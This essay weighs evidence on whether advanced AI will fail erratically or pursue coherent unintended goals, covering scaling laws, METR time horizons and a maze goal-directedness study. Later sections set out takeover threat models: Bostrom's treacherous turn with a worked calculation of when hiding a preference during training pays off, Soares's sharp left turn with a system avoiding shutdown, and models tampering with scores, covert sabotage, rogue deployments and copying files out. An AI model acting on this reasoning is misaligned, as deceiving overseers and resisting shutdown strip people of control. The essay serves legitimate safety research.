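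They call a task hard if only a tiny share of possible sequences of actions would succeed, people can describe the result they want but not the steps, and the obstacles are new and varied. Curing cancer is hard in this sense because nobody can write out the instructions, while baking a cake from exact instructions is not.

Nobody can prepare a system for every obstacle in such a project, because there are too many and some are unknown in advance. The system therefore has to find a way past each one as it appears. Its plans may have nothing in common except that they lead to the intended result, so it needs a way to recognise which actions lead there. If it has got past a hundred obstacles on the way to a result, it will probably get past another of the same general kind. An observer can then predict its behaviour better from the result it is working towards than from any list of its habits.

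Barnett and Gillen also give a formal version. Mutual information, or MI, measures how much learning one thing tells an observer about another. A system has a "consequentialist" goal, meaning one that concerns outcomes, if

MI(early actions; goal achieved | later state of the world) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. In other words, once an observer knows how things turned out, learning what the system did adds almost nothing about whether it achieved its goal. If the patients are free of cancer and otherwise unharmed, the project has succeeded, whichever experiments led there.

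Whether a system has followed a rule such as "always act kindly" depends on its actions rather than their outcomes. Such rules can limit a system that pursues outcomes, but Barnett and Gillen think simple ones will tend to fail. A system forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, and one that searches creatively for ways to reach a result will tend to find gaps in the rules like this one.

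Barnett and Gillen claim only that a system able to do hard tasks must be robust enough for those tasks. It doesn't have to pursue a goal perfectly, just as a walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. In early 2024, they thought that models such as GPT-4 could look goal-directed on tasks close to their training, but that this broke down relatively often when the models met new obstacles.

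The ability that makes a system useful would also make it dangerous, and this is a better reason than the money pump to expect the kind of coherence a takeover needs. A commenter on RobertM's post imagines a system that became more capable at everything except breaking new problems down into ones it can already solve. It could outperform most people at most tasks but couldn't sustain a long project. It also couldn't solve new problems, which AI companies want their systems to do. Measurements of how long a task models can finish are therefore better evidence about this kind of coherence than error-incoherence is.

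We can infer less from the argument about how far a system's goals would extend. Barnett and Gillen's list of hard projects includes proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a system could persist through every mathematical obstacle to a proof without having any aims outside mathematics. A chess program similarly works towards checkmate and has no aims beyond the board. Curing cancer involves laboratories, money and other people, so control over these would help a system pursuing a cure. Even then, the system might pursue the cure only until the project ended. Barnett and Gillen need a further argument to show that the goal would be the wrong one. They argue that training shapes only what a system does, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.

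### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested goal pursuit directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, move through mazes one square at a time towards a marked goal. The model could see the whole maze as text. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls.

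The model chose the best available move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the problem and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

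The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Another maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, even this simple agent had mixed motives, yet it usually reached the goal.

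A model can make a wrong move because it represents the maze inaccurately or because it pursues the goal unreliably. To distinguish these causes, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got roughly 70% of the squares right, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal but only a vague layout of the walls. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct in the reconstructed maze, so many of its failures may have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze.

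The 58% is hard to interpret because, with only four possible moves, some of the agreement must be chance. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze and about 83% in the reconstructed one, so the real maze explained them better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing the model's uncertainty to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate positions raised the agreement above the real maze's figure, but it also made more moves count as correct.

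Another probe looked for plans in the model's internal activity before the model began reasoning. It predicted the next move 42% of the time and the next five moves in order 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. The model therefore seems to hold some information about its upcoming moves, though only a little about those further ahead. Simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably alter the model's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that this information causes the moves.

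Tests like this can show whether a model is able to pursue an assigned goal, but not whether it has goals of its own, because the researchers wrote the goal into the instructions. The evidence is also limited to one small model in a simple maze.

### How much coherence is enough

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) multiplied a system's capability by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. By this measure, a less coherent system can be more effective than a more coherent one if it is sufficiently more capable.

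| | Total capability | Fraction applied coherently | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Newer system | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

The newer system is almost four times as effective as the older one, even though it wastes 70% of its capability. It would become less effective than the older one only if its coherent fraction fell below 0.08. So the danger could still grow even if the hot mess theory is correct and coherence falls as intelligence rises.

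The multiplication works for incoherence that wastes effort, such as two departments doing the same work, but less well for incoherence that causes blunders. Suppose a secret plan has 20 steps and any blunder would expose it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan only about 12% of the time, no matter how brilliant its correct steps are. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A plan that must stay hidden therefore requires much more consistency than one that can survive a few mistakes.

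Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring effective capability by experiment. He also suggested that very intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found organisations with a mission. If intelligence and coherence started to rise together, he wrote, people should worry more about single-minded misalignment.

The market may favour coherence too. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, suggested replacing "intelligence" in the classic arguments about AI risk with intelligence multiplied by coherence. A brilliant but scattered system would struggle to take over the world, but also to compete with more coherent systems for customers, and possibly even to do well in training. The systems that companies deploy would therefore tend to score highly on this combined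 measure.

A second commenter read *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* as assuming that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and offered humans as a counterexample. The commenter rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas, who observe that humans are an inconsistent mess and conclude that humans are no threat. Yet people kill amoebas all the time by pouring bleach down the drain, without any consistent plan for them. Similarly, the survey's raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but it passes laws that bind everyone in the country.

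This reply refutes the claim that harm requires coherence, but it is less decisive about the gravest harm, since humans haven't wiped out amoebas. The dodo might be a better example, because people and the animals they brought with them exterminated it without anyone planning to. Yet humans are inconsistent in only some of the five senses. They waste effort and contradict themselves, but they also remember what they were doing yesterday, keep the same basic needs all their lives, and finish projects that take decades. The human case shows that a species can dominate others despite muddled preferences and poorly organised parts, but not that a system that keeps losing track of what it is doing could do the same.

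The commenter accepts that a weaker version of Sohl-Dickstein's claim might be true, that a powerful but less coherent agent may do less harm than we would expect from its power. But nobody knows how much less, and estimates of the agent's power may already reflect its incoherence.

The opposite reply concerns systems with many instances. Developers run many copies of a model at once, and without some form of memory each run starts afresh. A commenter on RobertM's post imagines a capable system that picks an objective at random. To keep pursuing it, the system has to retain a lot of information about it from one day to the next. If it loses that information, it may pick a different objective the next day and act incompetently, despite being able to do better. Copies that picked different objectives could also interfere with each other.

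This is a real obstacle for plots that need many copies or last longer than one run. It is smaller if the copies' errors vary but their aim stays the same, as with the hypothetical agent that always copies its files to an outside server. Copies with different aims might also cooperate for a while, since less human oversight would help most of them.

Developers may also provide the coordination by giving agents shared memory and organising them into teams. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether the rules of human institutions let many people work towards a more coherent goal than any of them would alone, and whether AI developers should therefore focus on frameworks in which many models work together. If such frameworks succeed, inconsistency between individual runs will provide less protection.

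### From looking successful to loss of control

Ryan Greenblatt writes in an essay for Redwood Research that today's models have a patchwork of habits that make their work look successful, rather than a coherent wrong goal. The essay describes two ways such a patchwork could still contribute to a loss of human control.

One route to danger is through flawed safety research. Greenblatt expects developers to hand nearly all safety research over to AI systems once the systems are capable enough, probably in a great hurry. Much of this research is open-ended and hard to check, and Greenblatt finds present models least trustworthy on such work. If the research looks sound but isn't, developers might build a far more capable system in the mistaken belief that it is safe. The system that did the sloppy research could cause this without having a goal of its own. The more capable system would still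 have to sustain a long plan to take over, so the premise would apply to that system instead.

An appendix written mostly by Alex Mallen describes the more direct route. Companies will probably start training models on real work, partly to fix the faults Greenblatt describes. The scores could then depend on events far beyond a single task, such as whether anyone ever discovers a shortcut the model took. A model trained this way might come to pursue apparent success more broadly and over longer periods, and learn to tamper with whatever determines its later scores. If it became capable enough, it might take control because that was the most reliable way to secure the success or reward it wanted. Other AI systems might report what was happening, but people could still be unable to stop it, even if they saw the danger clearly.

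The weakest step is probably the inference from separate habits to a single lasting aim. A model can skip the awkward part of a task and avoid tests that might expose a fault without having a plan. Some of these habits would even hinder one, since a model that tends to stop early is badly suited to a plan that takes months. Greenblatt also hasn't seen these drives lead to arbitrarily extreme behaviour. If Barnett and Gillen are right that stored strategies fail against new obstacles, training on long and varied work might replace the habits with a more general aim. But if the developers' checks are good enough, that aim could be to do the work properly.

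It is also unclear why a model that wants to look successful would need to control the world. If it cares only about today's task, fooling one reviewer is much easier and less risky than taking over. Taking over becomes attractive only if the model cares about its scores far into the future, or about keeping them safe from any interference. The appendix suggests that a model's motives might grow more ambitious and long-term while it is in use, which would give it a reason to take over, but there is little evidence of this in present models.

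The appendix also raises the possibility that a model might help other AI systems or people if it expected them to overthrow its developers and reward it afterwards. This would require much less coherence from the model, because its allies could supply the long-term plan.

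## Projecting a measured trend to more capable systems

There is little evidence that the motives of present models are growing more ambitious. The reassuring argument depends on this remaining true as models improve, because its third premise is that more capable systems will fail as present ones do. One defence of this premise assumes that failures change smoothly. If they do, researchers can measure how failures differ between weaker and stronger existing models and extrapolate the trend to more capable systems.

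### Scaling laws

AI developers make projections of this kind routinely. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Performance here usually means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Hägele and colleagues give the usual form for size:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

A power law for a language model's loss makes the loss proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by the same factor. When Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such a law to language models in 2020, they found an α of about 0.076, so a model with ten times as many parameters has about 16% less loss. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, the law is a straight line, so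 developers can fit it to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one before paying to train it.

Replying to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein defended the 2026 paper's forecast by arguing that the present AI boom rests on the discovery that scaling laws for losses often hold all the way from toy systems to intelligent models. He expects measured relationships between the parts of a model's error to be a better guide than thought experiments to how superintelligent systems will fail.

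A fitted curve has an advantage over a thought experiment because it gives a definite prediction that the next model can prove wrong. But the track record Sohl-Dickstein cites is for predicting loss, while his forecast is about the share of error that comes from variance. Loss followed a clear power law in the paper's optimizer experiment, but the variance share was less regular in real language models. On the hardest exam questions, it rose with model size in two families but not in a third, and Hägele and colleagues call the rise in Qwen3 noisy.

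RobertM objected that the small networks in the optimizer experiment erred because they lacked ability, not because they had a different propensity. The same objection applies to language models. A small model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably doesn't know the chemistry. Larger models know more, so this kind of bias shrinks, and it would shrink whether or not they also had unintended goals. The trend therefore can't be used to predict whether more capable systems will have such goals.

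Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing. He replied that a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a lack of ability can cause one. He also pointed out that developers work hard to reduce the total error but make no real effort to change its composition. In his view, everyone expects models to get better at the objectives they are trained on, and the question is what their remaining errors will look like.

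His reply works for forecasts about the same sort of test. Someone who wants to know how the next model will fail at exam questions can extend the curve without knowing why the errors occur. It works less well for forecasts about scheming or power-seeking, because those errors have a different cause. If all the bias in the sample comes from missing knowledge, its slope measures how fast models acquire knowledge, not how fast training would remove a wrong goal. A commenter who defended the paper against RobertM similarly thought it only very slightly supports the view that highly advanced systems will get muddled more often than they scheme.

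### A trend that reverses

Even a perfectly measured trend can mislead if one part of the error is too small to notice at first. In a hypothetical example, N is a model's size relative to the smallest model in a study, and the two parts of its error follow these laws:

bias² = 0.8 × N^(−0.6)

variance = 0.2 × N^(−0.3)

Bias and variance both shrink as models grow, but bias shrinks faster, as it did in the optimizer experiment. Variance makes up 20% of the error at N = 1, about 67% at N = 1,000 and 94% at N = 1,000,000. A researcher who saw this pattern would conclude that very large models fail almost entirely by accident.

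Now suppose the developers' training target differs slightly from what they wanted. A more capable model matches the target more closely, but the gap between the target and what the developers wanted stays the same. We can represent this gap by adding a constant 0.02 to bias², assuming the gap is unrelated to the model's other bias, so that the squares add.

| Relative size N | Bias² without the gap | Variance | Error-incoherence without the gap | Error-incoherence with the gap |
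|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

With the gap, error-incoherence rises until N is about 470 and then falls. A researcher whose largest model had N = 100 would have seen only a rise and forecast the opposite of what happens at N = 1 million. The gap accounts for 2% of the smallest model's error and 86% of the largest model's.

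The largest model still makes far fewer errors than the smallest. But nearly all of its remaining errors are in the same direction, and this changes which safeguards work. Averaging 16 attempts by the largest model would remove 88% of its error if there were no gap, but only 13% with the gap.

Hägele and colleagues also worry about this outcome. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the one the developers intended. But they believe their tasks contained no meaningful misspecification, because an exam question has a right answer and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Their experiments could therefore measure the trend only where the training objective matches the intended one. The forecast that advanced AI will fail inconsistently depends on whether real training objectives are as well specified as exam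 answers, and the study has no data on that.

Better measurements of the same kind might not reveal the gap either. If a call centre scores its staff by the number of calls they close, and an auditor also counts closed calls, the auditor will find no error. The gap shows up only when someone compares the results with what the company wanted, which is harder to measure.

The gap doesn't have to stay constant, either. If developers notice it and correct the target, error-incoherence could keep rising. But a more capable model may also find ways of scoring well that a weaker one would have missed, as the boat-racing agent did when it circled for points, and the gap would then grow. The example shows only that the early part of the curve isn't enough to tell which of these will happen.

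### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether a smooth trend in loss can be used to forecast the failures people fear. Loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, whereas those failures are particular behaviours.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said that nobody could have predicted such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

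Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models get larger came from the way answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gives a correct answer about once in a thousand attempts. As its accuracy per digit improves steadily to 80%, 90% and 99%, its score seems to jump, reaching 11%, 35% and 90%.

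Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

The reply explains many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring about safety, because some harms are all-or-nothing too. For example, a plan to copy a model's files past ten security checks fails if any one check stops it. Observers who recorded only whether such plans succeeded would see almost no successes for years and then many, although measuring success at each check could have warned them of the increase. The dispute was therefore partly about what to measure, and evaluators should measure the components of a dangerous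 ability before the whole ability appears.

Later work suggests that prediction is possible in some cases but unreliable in general. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But on a test of judging whether a past bet had been wise given the odds, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

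Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities still appeared only once a model's loss had fallen below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. In the same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues traced part of the difficulty of predicting abilities to multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options offered, which its overall loss doesn't determine. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict scores on particular tasks from smaller models, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

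The problem came up again in late 2026, when figures from OpenAI showed its models' loss improving faster than the earlier trend, while two broad indices of capability showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss measures one prediction at a time, but a model taking a test can often reason at length before answering, and models may differ in how well they use that reasoning. Two models with the same loss could therefore get quite different scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

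Error-incoherence on exam questions is calculated from scores on particular tasks, and quantities of this kind have been hard to predict. Scaling laws have predicted the loss well, but that is only limited evidence that a trend in error-incoherence will continue in more capable systems.

### The trend in task length

Another measured trend, in the length of tasks that models can complete, points towards more danger because any takeover would be a long task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

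METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

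In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and it then built a harder set. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

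Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have predicted a horizon of about 6 hours by November 2026. The measured figure of 27 hours is more than four times that, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. The speed of the trend matters a great deal for forecasts. Starting from 27 hours, another year of doubling every seven months gives a horizon of about 90 hours, while a year of doubling every 3.6 months gives about 270.

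Forecasters who watch the trend closely have also misjudged it, or thought they had. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year. Soon afterwards, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that it was weak evidence about whether the 24-hour forecast was too low, and the 27 hours reported in November is quite close to that forecast.

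The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

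However, a doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models may have passed through the easy stretch quickly without improving as much as the chart suggests.

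It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a computer can check. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

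Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and acknowledges that agents do worse on messier ones. It has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. If this holds for messy work, Naam's figures suggest that progress there is delayed more than limited, though Naam also finds that the gap is widening. A takeover would be very messy work, so a 27-hour horizon on tidy programming tasks doesn't mean a model could sustain a 27-hour plot against people trying to stop it.

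### Why longer tasks and more varied errors can rise together

These results are compatible with the finding that AI systems' errors vary more the longer they work. A simple model shows how systems can become more erratic over long tasks and still keep finishing longer ones.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, at random, and any mistake ruins the task. It completes a 69-step task half the time, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. A better agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of its steps can complete a 693-step task half the time, so its horizon is ten times longer.

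The better agent still fails half the time on tasks at its own limit, but those tasks have 693 steps where it might go wrong instead of 69, so its failures can be more varied than the weaker agent's. On the original 69-step task, it fails about 7% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker agent. If we score each attempt as a pass or a fail, error-incoherence on that task rises from 0.50 to 0.93, so by this measure the better agent fails more erratically even though it performs better on every task.

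In the optimizer experiment, Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. It levelled off at a lower value in the smaller networks because, after a certain point, they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck, which made their errors very consistent. The larger networks kept going, so their errors could vary more.

So the two trends are compatible, and the rise in error-incoherence doesn't by itself mean that models are losing the ability to carry out long plans. But random mistakes still limit plans that must not fail. In the simple model, the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are 69 times shorter than those it completes half the time. An agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would therefore have a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks,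 but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

Real agents fail less randomly than the simple model assumes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These figures cast some doubt on the premise that present models fail mostly in erratic ways. Under pass-or-fail scoring, the tasks that GPT-5 always failed contribute only bias, so variance can make up at most about 17% of its total error on this group of tasks. The programming tests that Hägele and colleagues used record more detail, and an agent that fails a task six times may fail in six different ways. Still, the tasks GPT-5 would fail were much more predictable than the term "random mistakes" suggests. It most likely failed them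 because it lacked some necessary ability. This is not evidence of a wrong goal, but a second attempt would not fix it either.

### Two company policies

AI companies have to decide whether to act on projections like these or wait for direct observations. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, concentrates on risks observable today. A reasonable argument for this is that companies can measure present failures and test whether remedies work, while effort spent on a projected failure is wasted if the projection is wrong.

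The approach depends on harms giving some warning while they are still small. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents. They think this may not work for AI, because some of the possible harms are irreversible and because abilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management practice. Cohere's came last with 8%, the median was 18%, and Anthropic's scored highest with 34%. These totals cover everything from audits to board oversight, so they don't specifically assess Cohere's focus on the present. Most of the companies scored close to zero on one relevant criterion, commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

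A company that waits for an observation also needs time to respond to it. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, and the company starts building it when it first sees a model with a 27-hour horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models will have a horizon of about 86 hours by the time the safeguard is ready.

In November 2026, Anthropic used a projection to decide that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic stated this. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos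 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

Outside evidence supported the projection. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. A threshold for expected *failures* would need similar support. Error-incoherence can't yet provide it, because it rises with model size in some families and falls in others, and because tests so far have left out misspecified objectives.

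## Arguments that future systems will break the pattern

Extending any trend, including one in error-incoherence, assumes that the next systems will continue it. Many critics of the reassuring argument instead expect a discontinuity, a change after which a pattern seen in earlier systems no longer holds. If they are right, more capable systems could fail in a completely different way even if every measurement of present models is correct.

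The critics have at least four changes in mind. These are easy to confuse because one event could cause several at once. But they depend on different premises, and evidence about one can be irrelevant to the others.

| Discontinuity in | What changes | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The system can do something that earlier ones couldn't | A child wobbles on a bicycle for weeks, then rides off |
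| Incentives | Acting against its developers would now succeed | A prisoner obeys every rule until there is a gap in the fence |
| How goals form | The system works out for itself what to pursue | A student destined for the family business thinks it over and becomes a painter |
| Deployment | People give the system more authority and check it less | A trainee pilot flies without the instructor |

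### A sudden gain in ability

The argument from ability assumes that serious danger requires an ability that present models lack, and that this ability will appear unexpectedly once systems pass a certain size or amount of training. If so, today's models should fail clumsily and harmlessly at things like long-term deception. The next model might succeed, and the earlier failures would not have helped anyone predict it.

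The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discusses such changes in a series of essays, *More Is Different for AI* (2022). In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, he uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" for one that is also sharp. For example, people specialise in different kinds of work gradually as a population grows, whereas a nuclear chain reaction starts abruptly once enough uranium is packed together.

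In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, Steinhardt describes how Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium in an abandoned football stadium in Chicago. A pile of 56 layers would have done nothing, but a pile of 57, left alone, would have killed everyone nearby. Someone who judged the danger by the harm from the first 56 layers would have concluded that there was none. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he understood the physics and monitored the pile carefully, and he had cadmium rods ready to slow the reaction. He ran the reactor at half a watt for several minutes and then shut it down. Steinhardt points out that AI researchers don't yet have a comparable theory or comparable measurements.

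The most doubtful premise is that nobody will foresee the ability. The pile was harmless until the last layer, but Fermi could measure it approaching the threshold. Similarly, many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in language models turned out to have improved smoothly when measured with a finer score. In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, Steinhardt suggests guessing which abilities will come next by looking for ones that existing models lack and that would help a model predict its training data. This rule fits past examples such as arithmetic, but it fits step-by-step written reasoning less well and doesn't specify when an ability will arrive.

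Suddenly gaining an ability also wouldn't give a system any reason to use it against people. Predicting that it would do so requires a claim about the system's goals.

### A first chance to succeed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. The argument assumes that the system has a goal its developers didn't intend, understands that they would correct the goal if they noticed it, and cares enough about the distant future to wait.

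If these assumptions hold, a smooth gain in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose that taking control is worth 10 points to a system, cooperating is worth 1, and getting caught is worth 0. Rebelling then has a higher expected value than cooperating only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. A system that always cooperates when its chance of success is 9% will therefore rebel when the chance reaches 11%, although its goal is the same and its ability has hardly changed.

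*ML systems will have weird failure modes* explains why a system with its own preferences would behave well in training. Training changes a network when its actions score badly, so a system that acted on those preferences would soon lose them. If it instead does exactly what its developers reward, training has little to correct, and the preferences survive until the system is in use.

Whether a system hides its own preference during training depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In a hypothetical example, training lasts 100 steps. A system that acts on its preference from the start gains one point a step for 10 steps, until training removes the preference. If it waits instead, it gains nothing during training and one point a step forever afterwards. If the system values each step 1% less than the one before, waiting is worth about 37 points to it and acting at once just under 10. At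 a discount of 5% a step, waiting is worth only about 0.1 points and acting at once about 8, so the system would reveal its preference immediately.

If the argument is right, the behaviour of present models should depend on how well they understand their situation. Models that understand little should show their unintended goals openly. Some that understand more should misjudge their chances, act too early and get caught, while those that understand a lot should behave well whenever people might be watching. Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage in a simulated workplace, which it admitted when asked directly, resembles such a premature attempt. METR investigated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment",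 a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a deployment falls far short of taking control of the world, but if small attempts become possible well before large ones, people may get some warning.

The hardest premise to defend is that such a system would have a hidden, far-sighted goal. Steinhardt himself lists several doubts about it. A model that shares its developers' aims would score just as well in training as a deceptive one, so the argument can't show which of them training will produce. What the developers reward is usually simpler to learn than a long-term plan, so a model may understand and adopt it first. Most agents, including people, don't maximise any fixed quantity. Detailed stories about the future are also almost always wrong.

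Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* makes that estimate for AI that transforms the world, while Greenblatt's estimate for the first systems able to make top experts obsolete was 25%. Their definitions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. Steinhardt still expects something like the treacherous turn to be possible in systems that have drives comparable to hunger or curiosity instead of one explicit goal.

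### Goals that change when a system thinks for itself

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts a "sharp left turn", a change that could happen even if the system had not been deceptive beforehand. He thinks an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it trained in, so that it can master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects that the good behaviour it learned in training will not extend to these new situations.

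His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire as a result. Humans later became able to understand genetic fitness and could have pursued it deliberately, but instead they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares thinks the same thing will happen to AI because abilities and goals respond differently to training. Many tasks reward accurate thinking, so they all push a system towards the same general methods. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers prefer. Some training, such as training a system to accept being shut down, even works against those general methods. A system that reasons well will notice that shutdown interferes with almost any goal, so its habit of accepting shutdown may not last.

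He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let designated people remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then a system makes the left turn, its abilities grow rapidly, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown.

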